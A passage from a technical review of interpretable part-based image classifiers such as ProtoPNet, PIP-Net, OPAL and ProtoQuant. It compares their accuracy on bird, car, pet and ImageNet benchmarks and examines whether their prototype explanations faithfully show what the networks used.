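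If both assumptions hold, the total error is at most the sum of the errors for each attribute plus twice the error of the circuit. Error here means the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. With four attribute errors of 0.02 and a circuit error of 0.03, the total error is at most 0.14. A designer can compare these terms to see which component most needs improvement.

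The number of combinations limits the method. Chen and colleagues used at most five attributes in their tests. The 112 attributes of CUB would have about $5\times10^{33}$ combinations, far too many to add up one by one.

On AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the network with a learned circuit was 87.3% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a concept bottleneck model and 93.4% for an ordinary deep network. The circuit may not account for all of the five-point gain. When Chen and colleagues kept a linear head but grouped the attributes by type, attribute prediction accuracy on AwA2 rose from 82.2% to 89.7%.

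The last stage of training could also cause leakage, because it adjusts the attribute network and the circuit together using a penalty that depends only on the class. Nothing in that penalty ties each attribute score to the attribute it is named for. On AwA2, this stage raised accuracy from 68.5% to 87.3% with the learned circuit and from 23.5% to 68.5% with the handwritten rules. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues compared the most probable explanations of correct predictions with the true attributes, and the two nearly always matched, except with the handwritten rules on AwA2. This is good evidence that the most probable combination of attributes usually keeps its meaning, although the check leaves out wrong predictions and the combinations that contribute less.

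When the network predicts the wrong class, it gives a counterfactual explanation, which is a set of attribute probabilities that would have led to the right class. In one example, it classified two handwritten digits as adding up to 11, and changing the second digit from 4 to 9 gives the correct sum of 16. This lets a reader check every step from attributes to class. The attribute network is still a black box, however, and Chen and colleagues warn that it might map background features to an attribute.

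### Rules selected by a network

In most concept bottleneck models, a reader can see how the concepts lead to the class but not how the network arrived at the concepts. Debot and colleagues try to explain some of the concepts too. Their network, H-CMR, predicts a few concepts directly from the image and uses logical rules to derive the others from them. In each rule, another concept can be required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant. Components have the same three roles in classification-by-components, but an H-CMR rule holds only if all its conditions are met.

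For each derived concept, H-CMR learns a short list of rules, five in the experiment on CUB. A neural network looks at the image and at the concepts that the rules mention, and gives each rule a selection probability $s_k$. The probability of the concept is

$$P(C=1)=\sum_k s_k\,\ell_k,$$

where $\ell_k$ is 1 if rule $k$ holds and 0 if it does not. Two of the rules learned for CUB concern the concept "black throat". One requires that the throat is not yellow. The other requires black upperparts, a brown forehead and a throat that is not yellow. Suppose that the bird has black upperparts but neither a yellow throat nor a brown forehead, and that the selection probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Only the simpler rule holds, so the probability of a black throat is 0.8. H-CMR rounds it to "yes" before using it in further rules. A learned order of the concepts prevents circular definitions.

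Because concepts in H-CMR depend on each other, correcting one can change others. If a person changes "yellow throat" to "yes", both rules fail and "black throat" becomes "no". In models that predict each concept separately, the person would have to correct both concepts. Debot and colleagues report that corrections improve the remaining concepts much more in H-CMR than in a network that predicts them independently. On CUB, however, another model that captures the correlations between concepts did better than H-CMR when concepts were corrected in random order.

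The selection step is the weak point, because the selecting network can make the whole decision while the rule that the reader sees contributes nothing. Debot and colleagues prove that H-CMR can represent any yes-or-no classification, whatever the concepts are, if each concept has at least two rules. Their proof uses two opposite rules, such as "scarlet tanager if the chest is red" and "scarlet tanager if the chest is not red". If the chest is red, the selecting network can choose the first rule to get a "yes" or the second to get a "no". If the chest is not red, it does the reverse.

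The proof shows that such behavior is possible, not that training produces it. A term in the training penalty favors rules that fit the concepts of the positive examples, which encourages more specific rules. But each of the two opposite rules also fits whenever the network selects it for a "yes", so the term doesn't exclude them. Rounding the concepts doesn't prevent this behavior either, because the network that selects the rule receives a summary of the image as well as the concepts. Image information missing from the concept scores can therefore still affect the decision through the choice of rule.

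Some of the learned rules are sensible. For pairs of handwritten digits, under one rule, the sum is 7 if the first digit is 5 and the second is 2. Other rules only describe the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, H-CMR learned that something with a long neck has hooves, which is true of horses but not of ostriches. Debot and colleagues note that the rules describe the network's reasoning rather than causes in the world.

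A reader can inspect all the rules before the network sees any photograph, and replace a bad one. Software can also check whether the rules guarantee, for example, that the network never predicts black wings and white wings together. Such a guarantee holds whichever rules the network selects. *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses known rules to correct concept scores. If a manipulated image leads a bottleneck model to explain "dog" with "wings", the system detects the conflict, repairs the scores and predicts the class again.

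### The same three roles, joined by AND

The closest logical counterpart to classification-by-components comes from Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*. Each concept has a weight $A_j$ between −1 and 1 in a rule. A weight of 1 means that the rule requires the concept, −1 that it requires the concept's absence, and 0 that the concept does not matter. If $c_j$ is the probability of concept $j$, the probability of the rule is

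$$a\prod_j\big(1-A_j^+(1-c_j)\big)\big(1-A_j^-c_j\big),$$

where $A_j^+$ is the weight if it is positive and $A_j^-$ is its size if it is negative. The factor $a$ is the probability that any requirements missing from the data are also met. A class can have several rules and needs only one of them to hold, so these networks can also represent species A and B.

For the handwritten "1" from the earlier examples, let the bar have a weight of 1, the loop −1 and the serif 0. With detection probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and $a=1$, the rule multiplies 0.9 for the bar's presence by 0.9 for the loop's absence, which gives a probability of 0.81. An equal-weight average of the two would be 0.9. If the network detects a loop with certainty, the average falls to 0.45 and the rule's probability falls to 0. The single signed weight also removes an ambiguity in classification-by-components, which can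 require a serif half positively and half negatively and so add a constant to the class probability. With a signed weight, a concept that matters in neither direction can only have a weight near 0.

During training, the weights can be fractions, which Perreault and colleagues concede are hard to interpret. In their example, a rule has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". A green ball that is not heavy satisfies the rule with a probability of 0.30, and a ball that is neither green nor heavy satisfies it with a probability of 0.85. After training, they replace each weight with −1, 0 or 1, whichever gives the lowest error on the training data. The rule becomes "a ball that is not green", which a reader can check without arithmetic.

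Perreault and colleagues tested the method on logical networks and tables of data, not on images. It recovered the exact rules for a win in tic-tac-toe from final board positions. The contents of each square are known with certainty, and when the inputs are certain and the weights are rounded, the formula agrees exactly with ordinary logic (as long as $a$ is 1). Part detections in photographs are rarely certain, and the formula multiplies them as if they were independent, even when one twig hides several parts.

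## How much accuracy do these classifiers give up?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a part-based design loses by training two networks on the same photographs with the same backbone, so that only the later stages differ. Chen and colleagues did this for ProtoPNet in 2019, using six backbones and CUB photographs cropped to the bird. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

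| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 points of accuracy. With the two VGG backbones it beat the ordinary network, but those two ordinary networks were the weakest of the six. If the backbone can be chosen freely, the loss is 2.1 points, from 82.3% for the best ordinary network to 80.2% for the best ProtoPNet. On CARS, the difference was at most 3 points.

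*What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), which pairs image ProtoPNets with genetic data, shows a similar pattern in balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. Compared with an ordinary network using the same backbone, ProtoPNet scored 2.3 points higher with VGG-16 and 0.7 higher with ResNet-50, but 3.5 lower with DenseNet-161, the backbone with which the ordinary network did best.

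Chen and colleagues combined three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped birds, more than any ordinary network in the table. They compared this combination with single networks from other papers, the best of which scored about 85% on cropped birds without using part labels. Combining three ordinary networks would probably have raised accuracy too, so the result doesn't show that ProtoPNets match ordinary networks.

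Classifiers that use named attributes can lose more accuracy. The concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary network.

### Recent scores on birds, cars and pets

Part-based classifiers have improved considerably since 2019. The table lists accuracies, in percent, from Saralajew and colleagues, Carretero and colleagues, and Janusz and colleagues. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network from 2022, and CaiT-XXS 24 is a small vision transformer.

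| Classifier | Backbone | CUB | CARS | PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised classification-by-components | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 | 92.6 | – |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS 24 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| LucidPPN | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary network, tested beside OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
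| Ordinary network, tested beside ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 92.4 | – |

The last two rows show the same kind of network, but their accuracy differs by 4.2 points on CUB and 4.6 on CARS. On CUB, the revised classification-by-components network beats the weaker one by 3.6 points and trails the stronger one by 0.6. Saralajew and colleagues compared their deep network only with other part-based models, so nobody knows exactly how much accuracy their rule gives up. If the stronger ordinary network is the right comparison, the loss is close to zero on both CUB and CARS.

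The scores in the table also depend on choices unrelated to how a classifier combines parts, so the table is not a ranking. The backbone alone can matter more than the method. The revised classification-by-components network with a ResNet-50 is less accurate on CUB than PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt-Tiny.

Cropping has an even larger effect. When Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three of their backbones on whole photographs instead of cropped ones, accuracy fell by 4.4 to 5.8 points. The models also differ in their pretraining data. For CUB, ProtoTree uses a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, whereas most others use one pretrained on ImageNet.

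Differences in tuning can also affect accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues used the same backbone as PIP-Net, so their comparison with it is one of the better-controlled ones. But they tried several margins for their own loss and trained for 144 epochs (passes through the training photographs), about twice PIP-Net's 70. They copied PIP-Net's scores from its paper. Their 3.5-point advantage on CUB may therefore come partly from longer or better training.

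Copying a score also separates it from its original baseline. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2% on CUB, 5.0 points below their ConvNeXt-Tiny. That ProtoPNet score matches the ResNet-34 version from 2019, which was 3.1 points below an ordinary ResNet-34. Researchers who run the same method themselves can also get very different results. For ProtoPool on PETS, Saralajew and colleagues measured 87.2%, whereas Carretero and colleagues list 80.8%. This 6.4-point difference is larger than the gap on CUB between the first and last part-based classifiers in the table.

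### Dogs and flowers

Carretero and colleagues also tested on photographs of 120 dog breeds and 102 kinds of flower. The table also includes Janusz and colleagues' results for ProtoQuant and for their own ordinary network.

| Classifier | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| OPAL | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| PIP-Net | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| LucidPPN | 79.5 | 95.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoTree | 58.9 | 17.5 |
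| Ordinary network, tested beside OPAL | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoQuant | 91.2 | 97.0 |
| Ordinary network, tested beside ProtoQuant | 92.0 | 97.1 |

How much accuracy a method gives up can depend on the dataset. PIP-Net matches the weaker ordinary network on CUB, but on dogs it falls 4.5 points short of that network and 11.2 points short of the stronger one.

ProtoTree's 17.5% accuracy on flowers is far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing, but too low to be useful in practice. The standard deviation over three runs was only 0.5 points, so a single unlucky run can't explain the result. Prototypes in general don't explain it either, since ProtoPNet also uses them and reaches 92.1% on the same flowers. Carretero and colleagues note that other papers also found low accuracy for ProtoTree, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that every class depends on the prototypes near the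 top of the tree. If these learn nothing useful, accuracy falls for every class, whereas a bad prototype in ProtoPNet mainly affects one class.

### Did interpretability make OPAL more accurate?

Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 combinations of backbone and dataset, with an average gain of 2.94 points. Taken at face value, a part-based design can raise accuracy. But the largest gains came from ResNets on CUB and CARS, where the ordinary networks did unusually badly. For example, the ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 72.6% on CUB.

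In 2019, Chen and colleagues got 82.3% accuracy from a smaller network, ResNet-34. Both teams cropped the photographs to the bird. Janusz and colleagues report 84.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table compares OPAL with the ordinary networks from both 2026 papers.

| Backbone and dataset | Ordinary network beside OPAL | OPAL | Ordinary network beside ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 72.6 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
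| ResNet-50, CARS | 71.9 | 84.3 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50, dogs | 81.3 | 81.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50, flowers | 92.8 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, CUB | 84.2 | 85.6 | 88.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, CARS | 87.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, dogs | 85.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, flowers | 95.6 | 96.1 | 97.1 |

OPAL is 0.1 to 8.0 points less accurate than the ordinary network in the last column in every row. In the only row where the two ordinary networks' accuracies match, ResNet-50 on flowers, OPAL shows no gain over either.

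The training recipe is the most likely cause of the weak baselines. Carretero and colleagues trained every network for 30 epochs with the same learning rate. The larger ConvNeXt-Base scored 2.1 points lower than ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB and 5.7 points lower on CARS, which suggests that these settings did not suit it. Janusz and colleagues used a different recipe that included blending pairs of training photographs, a common way to make networks generalize better.

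OPAL and its baseline used the same training recipe, so the comparison is fair in that sense, and OPAL learned better than an ordinary network under those settings. The comparison doesn't establish whether OPAL would improve a well-trained network or how much OPAL itself would gain from better training.

Most of OPAL's accuracy gain comes from its fixed class anchors and the layer they require, rather than from finding parts. Carretero and colleagues tested a version that keeps the anchors but averages over the whole grid, without max pooling or competition between parts. Its average accuracy over the five datasets was 90.1%, compared with 88.8% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny and 90.3% for the full OPAL, so it keeps about 1.3 of the 1.6 points gained. However, this version can't trace a part's score to a single place in the photograph.

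Replacing averaging with max pooling in the ordinary network lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 79.6% on CUB and from 87.8% to 75.7% on CARS. With the anchors in place, max pooling still lowered accuracy on CUB from 85.0% to 82.0%, but adding the softmax competition raised accuracy to 85.6%. A design that keeps only the best match for each part can therefore lose accuracy at that step and regain it elsewhere.

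### ImageNet

ImageNet has a thousand classes, from dog breeds to household objects, and most part-based classifiers have no published results on it. Janusz and colleagues compared ProtoQuant with InfoDisent, an earlier method that also leaves the backbone unchanged. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL with ConvNeXt-Tiny. The table gives the percentage of photographs whose highest-scoring class was correct.

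| Backbone | Ordinary network | Part-based classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | ProtoQuant | 77.86 | −2.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | InfoDisent | 67.80 | −13.05 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | ProtoQuant | 82.87 | −1.27 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | InfoDisent | 82.80 | −1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | ProtoQuant | 80.13 | −0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | InfoDisent | 79.20 | −1.50 |
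| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.7 | OPAL | 76.1 | −0.6 |

ProtoQuant and OPAL lose between 0.6 and 3.0 points of accuracy. With ResNet-50, ProtoQuant's loss means about 16% more errors. The advantage over InfoDisent is large with ResNet-50 but practically zero with ConvNeXt-Large, so results with one backbone don't reliably predict results with another.

Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 usually classify an image from a separate summary vector, but a part-based head needs the vectors of the individual patches. Janusz and colleagues therefore retrained the ordinary ViT-B/16 to average its patch vectors, which lowered its accuracy from 81.07% to 80.70%. ProtoQuant is 0.57 percentage points less accurate than this retrained network and 0.94 points less accurate than the original.

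OPAL's small loss calls for the same caution as its gains on birds, because the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny it is compared with scores 76.7%, about 4 points less than the ResNet-50 in the table, even though ConvNeXt-Tiny beat ResNet-50 on all four smaller datasets that Janusz and colleagues tested. How much accuracy classification-by-components loses at this scale is still unknown, because the 2019 test did not compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary ResNet-50, and Saralajew and colleagues tested the revised deep network on CUB, CARS and PETS instead.

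### Accuracy and the size of an explanation

A classifier that uses hundreds of parts for each decision may be accurate, but few people would read its full explanation. The table gives the approximate number of parts for each CUB score.

| Classifier | Accuracy on CUB | Parts behind one class score |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 10 of its own, plus small weights on others |
| Three ProtoPNets combined | 84.8 | 30 of its own, plus small weights on others |
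| ProtoTree | 82.2 | about 8 on the path to a leaf |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | fewer than 8 on average |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 5 |
| ProtoQuant, at most 10 parts per class, after further training | 86.1 | up to 10 |
| ProtoQuant, no limit | 87.6 | any number from the codebook |
| Revised classification-by-components | 87.8 | up to 768, present or absent |

The two highest scores belong to the classifiers that are not limited to a small number of parts. Janusz and colleagues measured how such a limit affects ProtoQuant's accuracy. In this experiment, ProtoQuant reached 87.76% with the full codebook, but only 67.21% when they kept just the ten parts with the largest weights for each class. Further training after the cut raised accuracy to 86.07%. The ordinary network reached 88.4%, so ProtoQuant is about 0.6 points less accurate without a limit, and 2.3 points less accurate with ten parts per class and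 further training.

The total number of parts in the codebook matters much less. Accuracy was 87.67% with 4,000 entries and 87.44% with 128,000. A designer can therefore keep the codebook fairly small without losing accuracy, but explanations may still be long because each class can draw on many entries.

For classification-by-components, the number in the table is an upper limit. Softmax gives every weight a value above 0, so all 768 components contribute at least slightly to each class. Saralajew and colleagues describe the learned plans as sparse, and many weights may be negligible. But they report accuracy only for the full plans, not for plans cut down to the few components in their pictures. ProtoQuant's drop in accuracy shows why the missing measurement matters, although the two heads may spread their evidence differently.

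More parts don't always improve accuracy. On CUB, OPAL scored 81.3% with one prototype per class, 85.2% with three, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten. On PETS, it scored 93.1% with one prototype, slightly more than with five. Carretero and colleagues observed that with ten prototypes, a few began to respond to areas with little meaning, including background. They suggest that a class has only a limited number of distinctive regions.

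### The cost of training

Part-based classifiers often need several training stages, and each extra loss term adds a weight to choose. The table counts the stages after the backbone's pretraining on ImageNet or a similar dataset.

| Classifier | Stages | Extra loss terms | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 3, which may repeat | cluster, separation, cross-class weights | – |
| PIP-Net | 2 | alignment, presence of every part | 10 + 60 |
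| Revised classification-by-components, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 3 | PIP-Net's terms in pretraining | 12 + 48 + 84 |
| ProtoQuant | 2 | distance to the codebook | 30 + 30 |
| OPAL | 1 | none | 30 |

With a ResNet-50, the revised classification-by-components network takes even longer to train, 254 epochs in total. Saralajew and colleagues train only the last few layers of the backbone, which takes less computation and was slightly more accurate on CUB (83.3%) than training all of them (82.8%).

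Janusz and colleagues measured 11.5 seconds per epoch on CUB with a fixed ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone and 22.0 seconds when they trained the backbone too, so ProtoQuant's 60 epochs take about as long as 31 epochs of full training. ProtoQuant starts from a trained classifier, so anyone without one must train it first.

OPAL is the simplest of these classifiers to train. For CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny, its head has 769,000 parameters, five times as many as an ordinary head but less than 3% of the backbone's 27.8 million. The head accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic needed to classify a photograph.

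## Do the explanations show people what the network actually used?

A part-based classifier usually explains a decision with pairs of pictures, each showing a boxed part of the photograph beside a stored patch that scored as similar. A reader who sees two heads will probably conclude that the network looked at the head and found the two alike. Neither conclusion follows from the arithmetic in the classification head, because both depend on what the backbone computes. Researchers have tested both conclusions by altering photographs and, in a few studies, by asking people to use the pictures.

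### Pixels outside the box

A convolutional backbone computes each number from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 cells. A cell depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one such layer, 5 by 5 after two, and 7 by 7 after three. The backbone also halves the grid several times, and each halving doubles the distance in pixels between neighboring cells. The area that can influence a cell, its receptive field, therefore grows quickly. For a cell in the final grid, it is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 899 pixels wide in ResNet-34. The photograph is only 224 pixels wide, so every latent patch in ResNet-34 can depend on every pixel.

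The box does not reflect this, because enlarging the 7 by 7 map of scores treats each score as if it came only from its own square.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. For each test photograph in CUB, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then altered only the pixels outside the rectangle, in 40 small steps that each aimed to lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on what is inside the rectangle, it would not change. They report

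- the location change, which is 1 minus the area shared by the old and new rectangles divided by the total area they cover;
- the fall in the prototype's score, in percent;
- how many more prototypes from other classes outrank it after the change;
- the accuracy before and after.

If a rectangle slides sideways by 14% of its width, the location change is about 24%.

Sacha and colleagues also tried two remedies during training. The first, an alignment penalty, runs each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything blacked out except the area where one prototype matched best, and penalizes any change in that prototype's score map. The second, masking, covers as many as six random rectangles with gray or noise in half of the training photographs. The table shows four classifiers with a ResNet-34 backbone, each before and after the remedy that worked best for it. TesNet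 is a relative of ProtoPNet that compares vectors by projecting one onto the other instead of measuring the distance between them.

| Classifier | Location change (%) | Fall in score (%) | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet with remedy | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
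| ProtoTree with remedy | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool with remedy | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet with remedy | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |

Changing only pixels outside the box can lower the score of ProtoPNet's best match by almost a quarter. This is a worst case, because the procedure searches for the most damaging change. It doesn't show that those pixels supplied a quarter of the score in the original photograph.

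The fall in score also depends on the scoring function. If a patch's distance from its prototype grows from 0.1 to 0.175, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls by 24% (with $\epsilon$ at 0.0001), but ProtoTree's $e^{-d}$ falls by only 7%. ProtoTree may therefore be as badly affected as ProtoPNet. The ranking supports this, since nearly as many prototypes overtake the best match in ProtoTree as in ProtoPNet, even though ProtoTree has only about 200 prototypes and ProtoPNet has 2,000. ProtoTree also loses the most accuracy, perhaps because a changed score at one node can send the photograph down the wrong branch.

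Location change has a different weakness. The edges of the rectangle depend on the whole score map, so the rectangle can move even if the matched patch keeps its score. After TesNet's retraining, the score fell by only 0.1%, but the location changed by 9%.

How well the remedies work depends on the dataset. On birds, masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall in score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. On CARS, masking alone had almost no effect. The alignment penalty alone, at its highest setting, reduced the fall in score on CARS from 28.4% to 1.7%, but the altered pixels still lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. The damage presumably came through other prototypes, since the one under attack barely changed, so checking only that prototype would have missed the problem. With both remedies, accuracy on CARS fell by only 1.6 points, from 88.0% to 86.4%.

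Two further results fit the explanation based on receptive fields and scoring functions. With VGG-16, whose receptive field is narrower, ProtoPNet's score on birds fell by 7.0% instead of 23.7%. TesNet stayed about as robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training penalties, so they suspect that its projection protects it. The alignment penalty lengthens training by about 40% on average because every photograph goes through the network twice.

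Another approach keeps the same network but changes how the explanation is displayed. According to Elhadri and colleagues, ProtoPFaith replaces the enlarged map with Shapley values, which divide a score among the pixels based on how much each one adds on average when combined with others. The reader sees the pixels that mattered, wherever they are. But if these are scattered across the photograph, the explanation no longer has the form "this part looks like that part".

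Sacha and colleagues did not test PIP-Net or classification-by-components. PIP-Net's finer grid allows smaller squares, but a grid cell's receptive field can still be much larger than its square. The deep version of classification-by-components uses PIP-Net's backbone, so its pictures need the same test.

### Matches for reasons that people cannot see

Even if the box is in the right place, the patch inside it may match the prototype for a reason that isn't visible. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files but leaves faint distortions. They compressed the photographs of a random 100 of the 200 bird species to 20% quality and trained ProtoPNets with three backbones on the mixture of compressed and uncompressed photographs. They then noted a prototype's score on compressed test photographs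 and replaced each photograph with its uncompressed original.

A person can barely tell the two versions apart, but the prototype's score dropped significantly. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the distortions had become important to the network's decisions, and that the explanations gave no meaningful sign of this. A reader would have seen two similar beaks and assumed the network had relied on the beak.

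The distortions were useful for classification because, in this data, recognizing compression narrows the choice from 200 species to 100. Something similar could happen in medicine if a hospital with more severe cases also stored its images in a different format. However, Hoffmann and colleagues added the cue deliberately. Their experiment shows that a prototype can depend on a property people can't see, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

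### Do parts stay in the same place?

A less direct test checks whether a prototype always matches the same part of the bird. Huang, Xue and colleagues proposed two measures of this in 2023. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different test photographs of its class. Stability measures whether it still matches that part after the researchers add random noise to the photographs. Both require photographs with labeled body parts. Of the five collections Carretero and colleagues used to test OPAL, only CUB has these labels. Their 2026 comparison combines published scores with some they computed themselves.

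| Classifier | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |

The newer classifiers do much better than ProtoPNet, but none does best on both consistency and stability. Carretero and colleagues suggest that LucidPPN is consistent partly because a separate network provides outlines of body parts during training. PIP-Net may be stable because its pretraining is similar to the stability test. The pretraining rewards the network for assigning a patch to the same part after the patch's colors or other properties change.

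PIP-Net looks better on purity, the measure its designers used, than on consistency. With a ConvNeXt backbone, it reached a purity of 0.92, but its consistency is only 49.8. Purity counts only the ten best patches for each part, while consistency also includes photographs where the match is weaker. The ten patches readers see may therefore make a part look more uniform than it is in ordinary use, although the two figures may also come from different versions of the network.

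A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its consistency and stability. ProtoTree is more accurate on CUB than ProtoPNet but has far lower consistency and stability. Removing max pooling and competition between parts from OPAL lowers its accuracy on CUB by only 0.6 points, but lowers its consistency from 50.5 to 40.3 and its stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

High scores on both measures don't rule out the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found. A prototype that responds to compression in smooth, dark areas might match a blackbird's head in every photograph and so have perfect consistency, even though it doesn't detect heads. Both measures also take the matched location from the score map, so they are computed for the wrong place if the prototype's score depends on pixels elsewhere.

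Both measures start from the place where a part matched. In classification-by-components, a class can also gain evidence because a component is missing. There is then no matching place to start from, so neither measure can be used to check whether the network was right to treat the component as missing.

### Color, shape or texture?

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) tried to show why a prototype matches a photograph. They altered one property of the photograph at a time and recorded how much the prototype's score changed. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or contrast, bent the shapes with a wave-like distortion, or smoothed away fine texture. If $g$ is the original score and $\hat g$ is the score after the alteration, the property's importance for that photograph is $g-\hat g$. For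 example, if shifting the hue turns a blue bird purple and the prototype's score falls from 4.0 to 1.5, hue has an importance of 2.5.

To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these values over all $n$ training photographs, giving more weight to photographs where the prototype matches well:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(g_i-\hat g_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i}.$$

Suppose a second photograph doesn't contain the part, so its score is only 0.5 and falls by 0.1. The plain average of the two drops, 2.5 and 0.1, is 1.3, which understates the importance of hue wherever the part is visible. The weighted average is 2.2.

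They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. Hue, shape and texture mattered a great deal for some prototypes and little for others, while saturation and contrast usually had moderate effects. The most useful results contradict what a person would guess from the picture:

- A prototype showing red webbed feet depended mainly on hue and hardly on shape. The test photographs from other species that matched it best confirmed that it detected red feet rather than webbed ones.
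- A prototype showing a red eye did not depend much on red. The best matches from other species had light and dark stripes around the eye.
- A greenish patch of a spotted catbird matched a patch of a different color because both had a dotted texture.

The general description of a prototype can still be wrong for a particular photograph. For one prototype, shape was the most important property overall, but some test photographs matched it because of their hue, texture or contrast. In those cases, a label such as "mainly shape" below the stored patch would mislead a reader.

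ProtoPNet's score is steep at short distances, so moving a patch from a distance of 0.05 to 0.1 looks about nine times as important as moving it from 0.5 to 0.55 (with $\epsilon$ at 0.0001). Comparing properties within one photograph avoids much of this problem, but comparing prototypes does not.

Nauta and colleagues tried to compare the properties fairly by adjusting the alterations so that each changed the backbone's output by the same average amount. But smoothing away texture can also blur shapes, so the properties are not fully separate.

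Their check that the descriptions carry over to new photographs is unconvincing. They calculated the general importance values separately from training and test photographs, compared them with Welch's t-test, and concluded that there was no significant difference. But they report p-values of around one in a million or smaller, which indicate that the averages do differ. The difference may be too small to matter, since a test with 2,000 prototypes can detect tiny differences.

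The method also showed that some prototypes were redundant. Of the 9,000 possible pairs of prototypes from the same class, 63 contained identical prototypes. Another 93 contained very similar ones, and in most of these pairs both prototypes depended on much the same properties. Listing identical prototypes separately counts the same match twice and lengthens the explanation without adding information.

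These importance values are themselves post-hoc explanations, which part-based classifiers were supposed to make unnecessary. However, the values are not substitute models of the kind that Rudin criticizes.

LucidPPN separates color from the other properties within the network, because its gray and color branches give separate scores. If only the color score is low, the reader knows that color caused the poor match, without needing altered photographs. Elhadri and colleagues point out that this clarifies only color, so the reader still can't tell whether a match in the gray branch came from shape or texture. The separation is also incomplete. Yellow feathers look lighter than dark blue ones in a gray photograph, so the gray branch can still use some of the color difference.

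### Several examples of each part

Showing several patches for each prototype lets readers see what the patches have in common. PIP-Net shows the ten best. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, which builds this idea into the prototype by replacing the single reference vector with a ball of learned radius. Every latent patch inside the ball gets the same score, and outside the ball the score falls with distance from the center. Any training patch inside the ball can therefore serve as an example of the prototype. This also makes projection unnecessary.

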